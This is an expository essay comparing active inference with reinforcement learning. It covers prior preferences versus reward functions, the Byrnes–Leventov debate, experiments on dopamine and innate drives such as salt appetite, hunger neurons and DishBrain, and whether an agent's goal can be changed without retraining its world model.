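The score of an action is its immediate risk plus the score the agent expects after choosing its best next action. This has the same structure as a value function, which adds the next reward to the value of the next state. The agent calculates scores backwards from the final move. Once on the ledge, the lizard would go to whichever rock is sunny, so the climb gets a good score.

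These results assume the agent already knows the rewards and the probability that each action will lead to each state. The numbers of states, actions and steps must be finite. If the agent can't observe the state directly, it also has to infer the state perfectly from what it does observe. Da Costa and colleagues point out that working versions of sophisticated inference usually approximate this inference, so they may fall short of maximum reward.

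### Matching a target in practice

When $\beta$ is finite, the difference between matching and maximising can affect simulated agents. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained agents to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite corner. The agents had to learn what their actions did. They considered all 256 sequences of four moves, only six of which reach the goal.

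Some agents had a separate target square for each step. When nearly all the preference was on that square, all of these agents reached the goal from episode 8 onwards. Other agents preferred the far corner at every step. They learned more about the grid but reached the goal less reliably, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 of 200. They had begun to rate some failed plans above ones that worked.

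Torresan and colleagues trace this to uncertainty about plans that the agents had rarely tried. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the preference assigns a probability of 0.98 to the far corner and 0.0025 to each of the other eight squares. A familiar route passes through three other squares before the corner. Its risk is 5.99 for each of those squares and 0.02 for the corner, or 18.0 in total. Now suppose the agent is so uncertain about an unfamiliar plan that it gives all nine squares equal probability at every step. The risk is then 3.13 per step, or 12.5 over the four steps, so the unfamiliar plan scores better.

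A reward maximiser that earned 1 for each step spent in the corner would expect 1 from the familiar route and 0.44 from the unfamiliar plan, so it would choose the familiar route. The active inference agent would make the same choice only if its prior preference made the corner about seven million times as probable as any other square. A designer who relied on the proof about large $\beta$ might therefore need a very large $\beta$.

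Most of the agents still reached the goal in most episodes. Another part of their calculation penalised unfamiliar plans, and they chose each move by combining support from many plans instead of following the top-scoring one. Torresan and colleagues also see a benefit in the low risk scores, which encourage agents to try neglected plans and learn where they lead.

### Value inside the model or beside it

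Reinforcement learning researchers also describe decisions as inference, in a framework called control as inference. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the main difference between this framework and active inference to how each builds value into its model.

Control as inference adds a yes-or-no variable to the agent's model for whether the agent is acting optimally. The probability of "yes" is $e^{R}$, with the rewards shifted so that none is above zero. If the lizard's reward is 0 for warm and −1 for cold, the probability is 1 when it is warm and 0.37 when it is cold. The agent supposes that the variable is "yes" and infers which actions would make that likely. Its forecast of the weather does not change, so plan B still has a 70% chance of warmth.

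This works only if the agent assumes that its actions are its only means of influencing events. Otherwise it could conclude from its own optimal behavior that the sun will shine. That would make it too willing to take risks when it plans.

In the version of control as inference that Millidge and colleagues derive for whole plans, a plan's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its expected reward. With the two rocks, the lizard chooses A 55% of the time and B 45%. An active inference lizard with the same rewards, $\beta = 1$ and a confidence of 1 chooses A 48% of the time and B 52%. Control as inference does not make a plan more probable because its outcome is uncertain, so it favours the plan with more reward.

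Active inference biases the agent's model towards the observations that the agent values, rather than adding a variable for optimality. Millidge and colleagues write that the model "loses a degree of freedom", because a probability that represents how desirable an observation is can't also represent how often it occurs. They tested this diagnosis mathematically by moving value into the part of the active inference model that links states to observations. When the agent can see the whole state, this change gives exactly the objective used in control as inference.

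They add that control as inference keeps a "clean separation" between perceiving the world and controlling it, while active inference blurs the boundary. Imagine that a lizard uses one distribution both to predict its temperature and to express what it wants. Its skin sends a signal that is equally likely whether the lizard is warm or cold, so the lizard relies on its prior. With $\beta = 1$ it concludes that it is probably warm, and with $\beta = 5$ it is 99% sure. A stronger desire to be warm would therefore make it worse at noticing that it was cold.

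An agent can avoid this error by keeping its forecast and its preference as separate distributions and comparing them, as in the planning step described earlier. Torresan and colleagues built their agents this way. The agents revised their model of the grid after experience, but their preferences stayed as the designers had set them. So some active inference designs mix value into beliefs, while others make the two easy to tell apart.

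### Byrnes's objections and Leventov's reply

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes agrees with the theory that the cortex predicts sensory input, learns from its errors and includes the person's own actions in its predictions. Someone about to stand up, for example, predicts that their head will move. But he objects when Friston extends this account to the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate.

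Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, answers Byrnes's original post section by section in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), and argues that none of the objections justifies abandoning the theory. In *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, Leventov blames much of the confusion on using one name for both a design for intelligent systems and a general theory of what agents are. This distinction helps with Byrnes's objections because few of them apply to both.

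#### Wanting without expecting

In a section added in December 2024, Byrnes argues that people can want things without expecting them, and vice versa. He considers this common sense and incompatible with the foundation of active inference.

The objection works against the claim that a desire to drink is just a prediction that one is drinking, but it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps its predictions separate from its preferences, such as the one that predicts it will get hungry in the dark room and leaves to eat.

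Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address a similar worry, that the mathematics has no term for desire. They also answer it by distinguishing between formulations of active inference. The distinction is useful for movement, because when the brain predicts the signals of a raised arm, we need not suppose that the person desires those signals. But in a choice between two rocks, $C$ plays the role we would ordinarily attribute to a desire.

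Leventov replied before Byrnes added this section, but explains in a comment below the reply that "belief" in active inference is a technical term for a probability distribution. In this sense, an agent can have a "belief" about the future that it thinks will probably turn out to be false. The usage is consistent, but it makes Byrnes's complaint about confusing language understandable.

Another reader asked why the goal should be a probability distribution, and thought that unless distributions offered something specific, active inference only restated ordinary utility in different terms. Leventov answered that real goals are rarely sharp, and that expected utility is a special case of active inference. The example of the two rocks shows a more definite difference, which is that a distribution can specify how often an outcome should occur, while a reward for each outcome can't. But a designer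 who only wants the lizard to be warm doesn't benefit from this.

#### A thermostat predicts nothing

A simple thermostat contains a metal coil that moves with the temperature and switches on a heater when the room gets too cold. Active inference describes the thermostat, like the lizard, as "predicting" a constant temperature. Byrnes objects that the thermostat predicts nothing. He defines an explicit prediction as a signal produced now and optimised to approximate a later signal. A weather-forecasting computer produces such a signal, but a thermostat does not.

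He also asks what happens when two thermostats control one heater, which runs only when both call for heat. If one is set to 18 °C and the other to 22 °C, the heater comes on below 18 °C. If either thermostat could start the heater, it would come on below 22 °C. These answers are easy to find by thinking about the switches. Someone who started with what the combined system "expects" would probably have to work out what the switches do anyway.

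Leventov replies that engineers design thermostats, whereas brains and neural networks develop through growth and training, so control theory may give a very incomplete picture of them. Leventov also complains that Byrnes never defines explicit prediction, although Byrnes gives the short definition above. The reply is a reason to want a more general theory, but it doesn't show that a thermostat makes predictions.

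This objection therefore applies to active inference as a general theory of agents when its supporters describe any self-regulating system as predicting. It does not apply to Torresan and colleagues' agents, which compute forecasts explicitly. The setting of the thermostat's coil specifies its goal, but the thermostat has no world model, so it offers no evidence about whether goals and world models are separable.

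#### Learning to predict and learning to act

Byrnes also argues that changing predictions to fit the world and changing the world to fit predictions need different algorithms, even if one equation covers both. If the lizard predicts a warm rock and finds a cold one, it immediately knows what it should have predicted, but not what it should have done, because it never sees whether the burrow would have been warmer. Learning to act therefore requires some form of trial and error. Byrnes adds that the critic in an actor-critic system does learn from a known correct answer, but he treats it as separate from the world model.

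Leventov agrees that brains almost always implement perception and action separately, but thinks it is also useful to study them as a whole. Leventov's example is a generative adversarial network, an AI system in which one neural network produces images and another tries to detect fakes. An engineer can examine each network separately, but the results depend on how the two interact. Leventov also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that perception exists to guide action. These points support studying perception and action together, but they don't contradict Byrnes's claim that the two learn in different ways.

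An active inference agent that plans can avoid part of the problem, because it never has to learn by trial and error which action is best. It learns a world model from prediction errors, for which there are correct answers, and then calculates a score for every plan. But it still updates its beliefs and chooses a plan by separate procedures, which minimise different quantities.

Checking every plan also becomes impossible as plans get longer. With four possible moves at each step, there are 256 four-step plans but about a trillion 20-step plans. Da Costa and colleagues list several remedies, such as searching only promising plans or training a neural network to plan. An agent that learns which plans are worth checking faces Byrnes's problem again, because it doesn't find out how good the ignored plans were.

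#### Which description fits the lizard?

Byrnes thinks the lizard's behaviour is easier to understand as reinforcement learning. Leventov replies that nobody has shown that a lizard runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, so researchers should ask which algorithm predicts its behaviour better. That is a fair request about real lizards, but Byrnes had assumed the algorithm for the sake of argument and argued that redescribing it adds nothing.

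Such a test could use the two rocks. A lizard that matches a target might choose the less reliably warm rock, but a reward maximiser would not. The test would show nothing if researchers picked $\beta$ after seeing the choice, because any value above 1.43 predicts the same behaviour as reward maximisation. They would have to estimate $\beta$ from some choices and use it to predict others. Curiosity would complicate the result, since a reinforcement learner with an exploration bonus might also visit the less reliable rock.

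Leventov prefers active inference partly because it is more general. It includes some forms of reinforcement learning as limiting cases, and Leventov says that the reverse is not true. The proofs about large $\beta$ support the first claim, under their assumptions. But when a theory can reproduce more kinds of behaviour, we need more evidence that an animal uses the extra flexibility. Leventov also expects the current theory to fail as a complete account of agency, because most minds can't combine all their beliefs into one consistent probability distribution.

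The reply's main experimental example doesn't decide between the theories either. Kagan and colleagues (2022) connected neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong and reported signs of learning within five minutes. Leventov thinks this behaviour is hard to explain without active inference. A reader answered that the improvement looked very small, and Leventov admitted to having only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract. Leventov also accepted that a form of reinforcement learning that values varied actions would be indistinguishable from active inference in such a culture.

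### Presence and separability

Under this translation, any active inference agent that favours some outcomes over others has the equivalent of a reward function. Its prior preference, $C$, contains the same information about those outcomes as a reward function, apart from the scale and the additive constant. If $C$ gives every outcome the same probability, the translated reward is the same for every outcome, so it gives the agent no goal.

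Torresan and colleagues write that specifying the prior preference $C$ "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". A designer can spread the preference over squares near the goal, which resembles giving frequent small rewards, or concentrate it on one square, which resembles giving a single reward at the end. Leventov treats preferences as a starting assumption of active inference that the free energy principle does not have to explain.

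Separability is harder to establish, because the translation is about what an agent chooses, not how it is built. Rosas and colleagues describe a related result, which goes back to the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, that different combinations of belief and desire can produce exactly the same choices. Suppose one lizard believes plan A has a 90% chance of warmth and plan B a 70% chance, and values warmth at 1. A more optimistic lizard believes the chances are 95% and 82%, but values warmth at only 0.5. The first lizard's expected values are 0.9 and 0.7, and the second's are about 0.47 and 0.41. Both choose A, and they would provably rank any other plan in the same order.

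An observer who saw only these choices couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from belief and how much from desire. The lizards' behaviour would diverge once they started learning, because the optimist would find its rock cold more often than it expected. To find out whether a goal is separable, researchers therefore have to look at how an agent stores its beliefs and preferences and what changes when it learns. Engineers may be able to replace $C$ in a trained agent if it is a separate list, but when one distribution serves as both forecast and preference, changing the goal also changes the forecast.

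Even with a separate list, it matters what the preferences are for. Torresan and colleagues note that larger active inference programs often treat the reward from an existing reinforcement learning task as one more observation, and give the agent a preference for high readings. Somebody still writes an ordinary reward function, and $C$ only makes the agent seek high output from it. The agent learns which states produce high readings as part of its world model. For example, a lizard might prefer to see a green light, which an engineer has wired to come on when the lizard is warm. If the engineer rewires the light to come on when the lizard is cold, $C$ stays the same, but the lizard has to relearn the part of its world model that connects temperature to the light.

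## What experiments on dopamine and innate drives show

An agent's choices can't reveal how it stores its goal, so researchers also record from brains and interfere with them. Their experiments bear on two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the brain broadcasts a reward signal, which is dopamine's role in actor-critic theories. The other is whether the brain has an innate source of value, something unlearned that makes some outcomes better than others. A lizard could be born preferring warmth even if its brain never broadcast a prediction error, a signal of how each moment compares with expectations. Finding a signal that matched the prediction error perfectly would still not show where the reward in the calculation came from.

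### Monkeys, juice and the prediction error

The idea that dopamine signals a reward prediction error became prominent with a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague on dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* summarises the results. When juice arrived unexpectedly, the neurons fired faster. When a visual signal reliably came before the juice, the neurons responded to the signal and not to the juice. When the expected juice did not arrive, they fired more slowly than usual.

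The lizard's prediction error at the rock follows the same pattern. It falls from 1 on the first trip to 0 after very many trips, and it would be −1 if the rock were then cold one morning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) puts the share of neurons that fitted this pattern at 55 to 80%.

Recordings alone can't show that the signal causes learning, so researchers tested this using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food and an experimenter then adds a flash to the tone, the rat learns little about the flash because the food is no longer a surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking task. The rats then did learn about the added cue, as if the reward had surprised them. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces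 spatially organized value representations* cites related evidence that stimulating dopamine neurons after an action can make an animal repeat it, and that suppressing them can stop natural rewards from reinforcing behaviour.

This is good evidence that dopamine neurons broadcast a teaching signal. It is weaker evidence for the exact equation, because active inference also predicts that the response will move from the reward to the cue. Active inference treats bursts of dopamine as rises in confidence.

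### Dopamine as a guide to causes

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that animals may learn more by looking back than by predicting the future. On this view, an animal that receives something important searches its memory for what came before. That takes less effort than making predictions from every sight and sound, because important events are rare.

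Suppose we divide a mouse's day into 100 short periods, and food arrives in ten of them. A bell rings in five of those ten periods, just before the food, and at no other time. Looking back, the mouse finds that the bell preceded half of its food. Bayes' rule, a standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, turns this memory into a forecast:

$$P(\text{food}\mid\text{bell}) = \frac{P(\text{bell}\mid\text{food})\,P(\text{food})}{P(\text{bell})} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.05} = 1$$

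Food always follows the bell, but half of the food comes without the bell. In this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Food is such an event from the start, and the bell becomes one after the mouse learns that it brings food.

Jeong and colleagues compared the two theories in eleven tests on mice. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum where support for the prediction-error theory had been strongest. In the first test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response should be highest at the start, when sugar is most surprising, and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The causal theory predicts a rise, because its signal depends on the animal's running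 estimate of how often sugar comes, which starts near zero. The response rose in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the rise was not simply due to their learning that they liked sugar.

Several of the other tests also set the theories against each other.

| What the researchers did | Prediction-error theory | Causal theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared sugar drops after short and long waits | Weaker response after a long wait | Stronger response after a long wait | Stronger |
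| Lengthened the delay between a tone and sugar from 3 to 9 seconds | Weaker response to the tone | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Stopped giving sugar after the tone | Response fades as the mice stop licking | Response outlasts the licking | Outlasted the licking |
| Gave a second cue while the mouse was still waiting for the sugar promised by the first | Dopamine dips at the second cue | Smaller but positive response | Smaller but positive |
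| Suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the sugar | The mice don't learn | The mice learn more slowly | Every mouse learned |

The result in the last row fits especially poorly with the lizard's calculation, which spreads value back one step at a time. If value spread that way, suppressing dopamine at the later step should have stopped any of it from reaching the earlier one.

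### How defenders of prediction error reply

Temporal-difference learning makes no predictions until someone specifies the states that value passes between. An animal waiting for sugar might treat the whole wait as one state, treat each second as a new one, or track how long ago the last drop came. Jeong and colleagues used conventional assumptions about these states and concede that they can't rule out every alternative. They add that the theory can't be refuted unless its defenders say in advance which states an animal uses.

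Defenders of the textbook theory have already adjusted it in this way. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 finding that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The textbook theory predicts no ramp, because nothing surprising is happening. But if value rises more and more steeply near the goal, each step is a small improvement on the last, and the same equation produces a ramp. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) explains ramps using the causal theory instead, so ramps don't show which theory is right.

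An experiment by Qian and colleagues addresses this more directly. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* compares a temporal-difference model with data from this type of experiment, in which animals spend five days learning that an odour predicts a reward. For the next five days, one group also gets extra rewards without warning, while another gets a different cue before each extra reward.

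In both groups, the original odour now precedes a smaller share of all rewards, so an animal that learns by looking back should lose interest in it. Under the prediction-error theory, the odour should lose more of its effect when the extra rewards are unannounced. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement. Waiting gains less value when another cue announces the extra rewards. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards did weaken the association more.

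*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the causal theory by suggesting that animals may come to treat two cues as alike when both precede the same reward. If so, every reward in the second group still follows a cue that the animals treat as the familiar one, and looking back from the reward would also protect the association. This is possible, but it gives the causal theory some of the flexibility that its supporters criticise in the rival theory. A better test would measure how much each animal confuses the cues and use that to predict how much interest it loses.

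The two sides also disagree about whether the equation that carries value back from reward to cue describes a process in the brain. Jeong and colleagues looked for a dopamine response that moved gradually from the moment of reward to the cue during training and did not find one. Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift the same year.

The speed of learning is another problem for the lizard's equations. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the amount animals learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. Suppose one mouse gets a cue and a reward every minute and another gets them every ten minutes. If the first needs an hour to learn, so does the second, although it has had about 6 experiences instead of 60. The rule held over a 20-fold range in the number of experiences. In the lizard's equations,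 the learning rate $\alpha$ is the same on every trip, so ten times as many trips should produce far more learning. A theorist could let $\alpha$ grow with the time between rewards, but nothing in the equations explains why it would. The causal theory does explain it, because in that theory learning happens only when a reward arrives, by comparing what preceded the reward with what usually happens.

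Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably in transition, and that researchers will either greatly improve the temporal-difference framework or abandon it. For now, the broad claim that dopamine helps animals learn about rewards is much safer than the claim that it carries $\delta$.

### Dopamine signals that leave reward out

Dopamine may also provide more than one kind of signal. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of tones, and go left or right for a reward depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. The researchers measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, near its back.

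In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with rewards and dipped when a mouse got none. In the tail of the striatum, it hardly responded to rewards but rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and it rose more when the turn was less predictable. Greenstreet and colleagues call this signal an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's habits predicted it. If a mouse goes left after a high tone half of the time, going left produces an error of 0.5. Once it goes left 90% of the time, the error is 0.1. Each error strengthens the link between the sound and the action, whether or not the action was rewarded.

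Three findings support this interpretation. The signal shrank as nine mice learned the task. It grew again in six trained mice when white noise replaced a familiar sound, although the movement was the same. It did not change significantly when a reward was bigger or smaller than expected. Stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice gradually biased them towards that choice, while the same stimulation in the ventral striatum did not. If the stimulation in the tail of the striatum felt like a reward, the mice should have preferred a place where they received it, but they did not.

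The signal matters for learning. Eleven mice with damage to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than ten healthy ones and never reached the same accuracy. But a simulated learner with only this signal did not learn the task. It began by going left and right at random, and because it repeated what it had done before, its choices stayed random. A learner with an ordinary actor and critic, which learn from reward, mastered the task, and a learner with both this reward system and the habit system mastered it faster. The reward system found the right action, and the habit system then copied and preserved it. In monkeys, similar habits have lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement.

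The experiment therefore supports actor-critic learning in one part of the striatum, but shows that this kind of learning doesn't explain dopamine everywhere. It also shows how an animal could act without a current goal. A mouse that turns left out of habit is repeating a choice that was once rewarded, and would keep turning left for a while if the reward moved.

Dopamine also responds to events that have no value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) taught rats that one neutral cue followed another before either was associated with reward. Dopamine in two regions of the striatum tracked the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later tracked errors in predicting reward. One of the regions was the nucleus accumbens, where Jeong and colleagues had tested the theory. If dopamine signals surprises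 of many kinds, part of the signal may train the world model. The broadcast would then still carry prediction errors, but not only errors in predicting reward.

### Rats that wanted salt before they had enjoyed it

The evidence for an innate source of value comes from other experiments. In one, reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught 12 rats to dislike a metal lever. Whenever the lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube put water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

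After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state none of the rats had been in before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats approached it as soon as it first appeared that day, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, and their interest in the sugar lever didn't change.

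The researchers gave the rats the salt water again only afterwards. The rats now licked their lips and paws, as rats do for pleasant tastes, about 40 times as often as before. When their sodium had returned to normal several days later, they were much less attracted to the lever.

A critic that stores only past values can't produce this behaviour, because nothing the rats had experienced could have raised their estimate of the lever's value. The rats must have combined a learned memory that the lever signalled salt with a current need for salt. They had never had a chance to learn that salt relieves that need.

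Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model in which the body's state alters a learned reward $r$:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \log \kappa$$

When the rat is in the same state as when it learned about the lever, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned reward is unchanged. If the lever's learned reward is −2 and sodium depletion raises $\kappa$ to 20, the new reward is about −2 + 3 = 1, and the rat approaches. But the formula doesn't explain why the need for sodium made only one of the three levers more attractive. That requires an innate connection between a shortage of sodium and the taste of salt in particular.

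Keramati and Gutkin's drive function provides such a connection because it has a separate set point for each need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to sodium. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and a mouthful of salt water adds two units of sodium. For a rat at its set point, the drive rises from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. For a rat five units short, the drive falls from 25 to 9, so the reward is 16. A rat that remembers the lever predicts salt can work out the new reward before tasting anything.

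Active inference could describe the rats' behaviour equally well. In that account, the rats would have an innate preference for a certain level of sodium and a world model that links the lever to salt. In Hawkins's terms, the neocortex would remember what the lever predicts, and the old brain would supply the need for salt. The experiment counts against theories in which all value comes from past rewards, but it doesn't favour a reward function over a prior preference.

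The sample was small, and Robinson and Berridge accept that training with the sugar lever may have made the rats more likely to find a lever attractive. They also cite earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats had to taste salt in their new state before they would perform actions that had once produced it. Perhaps an innate need can act through a cue in front of the animal but not through the memory of an action.

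Some needs seem to depend more on experience. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts the salt result with a study of thirsty rats that could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever, but rats that had drunk it only while hungry did not, apparently because they had never learned that it relieves thirst. So an innate need for water does not include innate knowledge of every drink that satisfies it. The genome may connect sodium shortage directly to a salty taste because that one taste identifies what the body lacks, and the animal may have to learn other such connections from experience.

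### Neurons for hunger

AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus named after a substance they release, become active when an animal has gone without food. Activating them makes a well-fed animal eat. If Byrnes's Steering Subsystem exists, these cells are plausibly part of it, because they signal a bodily need and can affect what the rest of the brain learns.

Researchers disagree about how these neurons do so. Betley and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the neurons' activity is unpleasant, so an animal learns to do whatever quiets them. Chen and colleagues argued that the activity makes food more rewarding. *Obesity*, a review of the biology of body weight, suggests both could be right, because the activity could be unpleasant when there is no food and rewarding when there is.

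The drive function shows why these proposals need not conflict. Suppose a mouse is two units short of energy, and an experimenter stimulates its hunger neurons until its brain registers a shortage of four. Its drive rises from 4 to 16, a reward of −12, so the stimulation is unpleasant. But a bite of food that supplies one unit now reduces the drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. Without stimulation, the same bite would have reduced it from 4 to 1, a reward of 3.

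The hunger neurons quieten as soon as a hungry mouse detects food, long before it is full, so their activity during the meal can't be what keeps it eating. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports an experiment in which researchers stimulated the neurons before giving mice any food. The mice came to prefer the food that followed, and after a single trial they would overeat it. So the neurons have an effect that lasts after they stop firing, which the simple calculation above leaves out.

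*AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* describes an experiment in which most AgRP neurons were destroyed in newborn mice. The mice later did badly in two tests in which they had to remember where to find food, but they did as well as other mice in a water maze and in learning to fear a threat. We would expect learning about food to suffer while general learning survives if a separate innate circuit signals to a general learner that food matters.

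The distribution of cell types provides more indirect evidence. In 2023, Langlieb and colleagues mapped the mouse brain by recording which genes individual cells use, and found a particularly large variety of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. Byrnes's theory predicts this, because a region that learns from scratch can repeat a few kinds of cell many times, whereas a region full of separate innate rules for hunger, cold and fear needs different cells for different jobs. But the brainstem also controls breathing and posture, which need specialised cells but aren't goals. A list of cell types can't show which of them make an outcome good or bad, or rule out innate wiring in the cortex.

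### Neurons in a dish that play Pong

A culture of cortical neurons has no hypothalamus to signal what matters. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such a culture could still learn to pursue a goal. The team grew mouse or human cortical cells on a chip covered with electrodes and connected the chip to a version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. Activity in some parts of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. The team named the system DishBrain.

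The cells received two kinds of stimulation instead of a reward. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same pulse 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells got four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If neurons act to avoid surprise, as active inference holds, they should learn to hit the ball.

The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the next 15. Rallies became longer with both mouse and human cells, but not on chips without cells, in cultures that received no information about the ball, or in simulations that moved the paddle at random. The test statistics were $t = 6.15$ for 101 sessions with mouse cells and $t = 10.44$ for 138 sessions with human cells. If each test paired the two parts of a session, dividing $t$ by the square root of the number of sessions gives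 an average improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells.

These effects look respectable, but they are easy to overrate. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 138 independent sessions would provide. The human cells also started out worse than the empty chips, so some of their improvement was just catching up. Whatever the cultures learned did not reliably last from one day to the next. The reader who told Leventov that the improvement looked very small had a point about the quality of play, though both kinds of culture ended up with longer rallies than every control group.

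Other critics, including Balci and colleagues in the same journal, objected to the paper's language in claiming intelligence and sentience. Kagan and colleagues had used "sentience" to mean only responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which does not require a culture to feel anything.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Only cultures that received the original mixture of predictable and unpredictable stimulation improved significantly during a session. For another group, stimulation stopped after a miss, and then the ball restarted. These cultures did not improve significantly, but in the later part of the session they did better than cultures whose ball bounced back into play after a miss.

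The silent condition is a small version of the dark room problem. Silence is the most predictable input, so cells that acted only to make their input predictable might be expected to miss the ball. Kagan and colleagues answer that a miss still led to more uncertainty than a hit because the ball restarted at random. They also found that the cells' activity became more disordered after silence than after random stimulation. They describe their evidence for the theory as supportive but not conclusive.

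A reinforcement learning theorist could explain the main result without assuming that the cells prefer predictability. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that rapid stimulation can strengthen connections between neurons. Stimulating the cells 100 times a second after a hit might therefore strengthen the connections that had just produced it, while the random stimulation after a miss disrupted the connections responsible. The rapid stimulation would then work much like a reward.

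On either explanation, the researchers chose which events brought which stimulation. Nothing in a layer of cortical cells makes it better to hit a simulated ball than to miss it. The team wrote that rule into the program. It also decided in advance which areas of the culture would sense and which would move the paddle, as *Playing Brains*, an article about the ethics of the system, describes. Both explanations predict that the cells would learn to miss if someone swapped the two kinds of stimulation. None of the feedback conditions in the second experiment tested this.

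DishBrain may show that neurons have a general tendency that people can use to train them, but the tendency doesn't specify a goal until something connects it to events in the world. Inherited circuits make such connections in animals, for example between a lack of sodium and the taste of salt. DishBrain's engineers made them by hand, and their rule for hits and misses served as a reward function even though it contained no reward.

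### Could innate value survive without the prediction error?

Even if dopamine did not signal reward prediction errors anywhere in the brain, the brain could still have an innate source of value. The theory that Jeong and colleagues propose as a replacement requires one. They write that "some stimuli are innately meaningful", and that other stimuli become meaningful by causing them. A mouse that learns this way needs a reason to look for the cause of a drop of sugar rather than the cause of the click of the machine that delivered it. Similarly, the action prediction errors that Greenstreet and colleagues describe can preserve a good habit only after something else has identified it as good.

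*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* tested more directly whether an innate drive depends on dopamine. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens with a drug had no effect on animals' appetite for salt. The drug did change how much water they drank, so it was working. The need for sodium can apparently drive behaviour without the dopamine signal that the prediction-error theory mainly rests on. Salt appetite may still depend on dopamine in some way, because the drug acted in only one region and dopamine neurons responded to salt differently when the animals lacked sodium. The experiment also didn't test whether the animals could learn a new cue for salt.

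Losing the prediction-error account would mainly affect the explanation of learning. Byrnes uses prediction errors to explain how a circuit that detects warmth can make a person want a sweater. Without them, he would need another explanation of how innate value reaches learned concepts. Perhaps the brain looks back for the causes of warmth, or plans with a world model and a prior preference. Both alternatives would still start from something innate, but it might not be a rule that gives every event a single number. The case that the brain contains a reward function would therefore be weaker than the case that it contains a goal.

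## Can a goal be changed without retraining the world model?

Suppose a household robot knows its way around a house. The hall leads to a kitchen and a landing, and the landing leads to a bedroom and to a study with a charger. The designers trained the robot to fetch water from the kitchen and now want it to go to the charger instead. They may change whatever specifies the goal, but the robot gets no further practice. If its goal is fully separable from its world model, it should head for the charger on its next trip.

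Psychologists have long given animals a similar test. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes a version based on Tolman's mazes. An animal explores a maze that contains no food, learns that food has appeared in one spot, and then starts again from the entrance. An animal that only remembers how much reward followed each place has no reason to take the shortest path, because it has never walked from the entrance to the food. An animal that remembers how the places connect can take the shortest path on its first try. The salt-deprived rats that approached a lever they had previously avoided passed a related test, in which only their need had changed.

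### Old values in a model-free robot

Suppose that the robot is a plain actor-critic learner with no world model. Such a learner is called "model-free". The designers can easily change the reward rule so that water earns 0 and charging earns 1, but the critic still gives the kitchen its old value of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded visit removes a tenth of what is left, so after $n$ visits the value is

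$$V_n(\text{kitchen}) = 0.9^n$$

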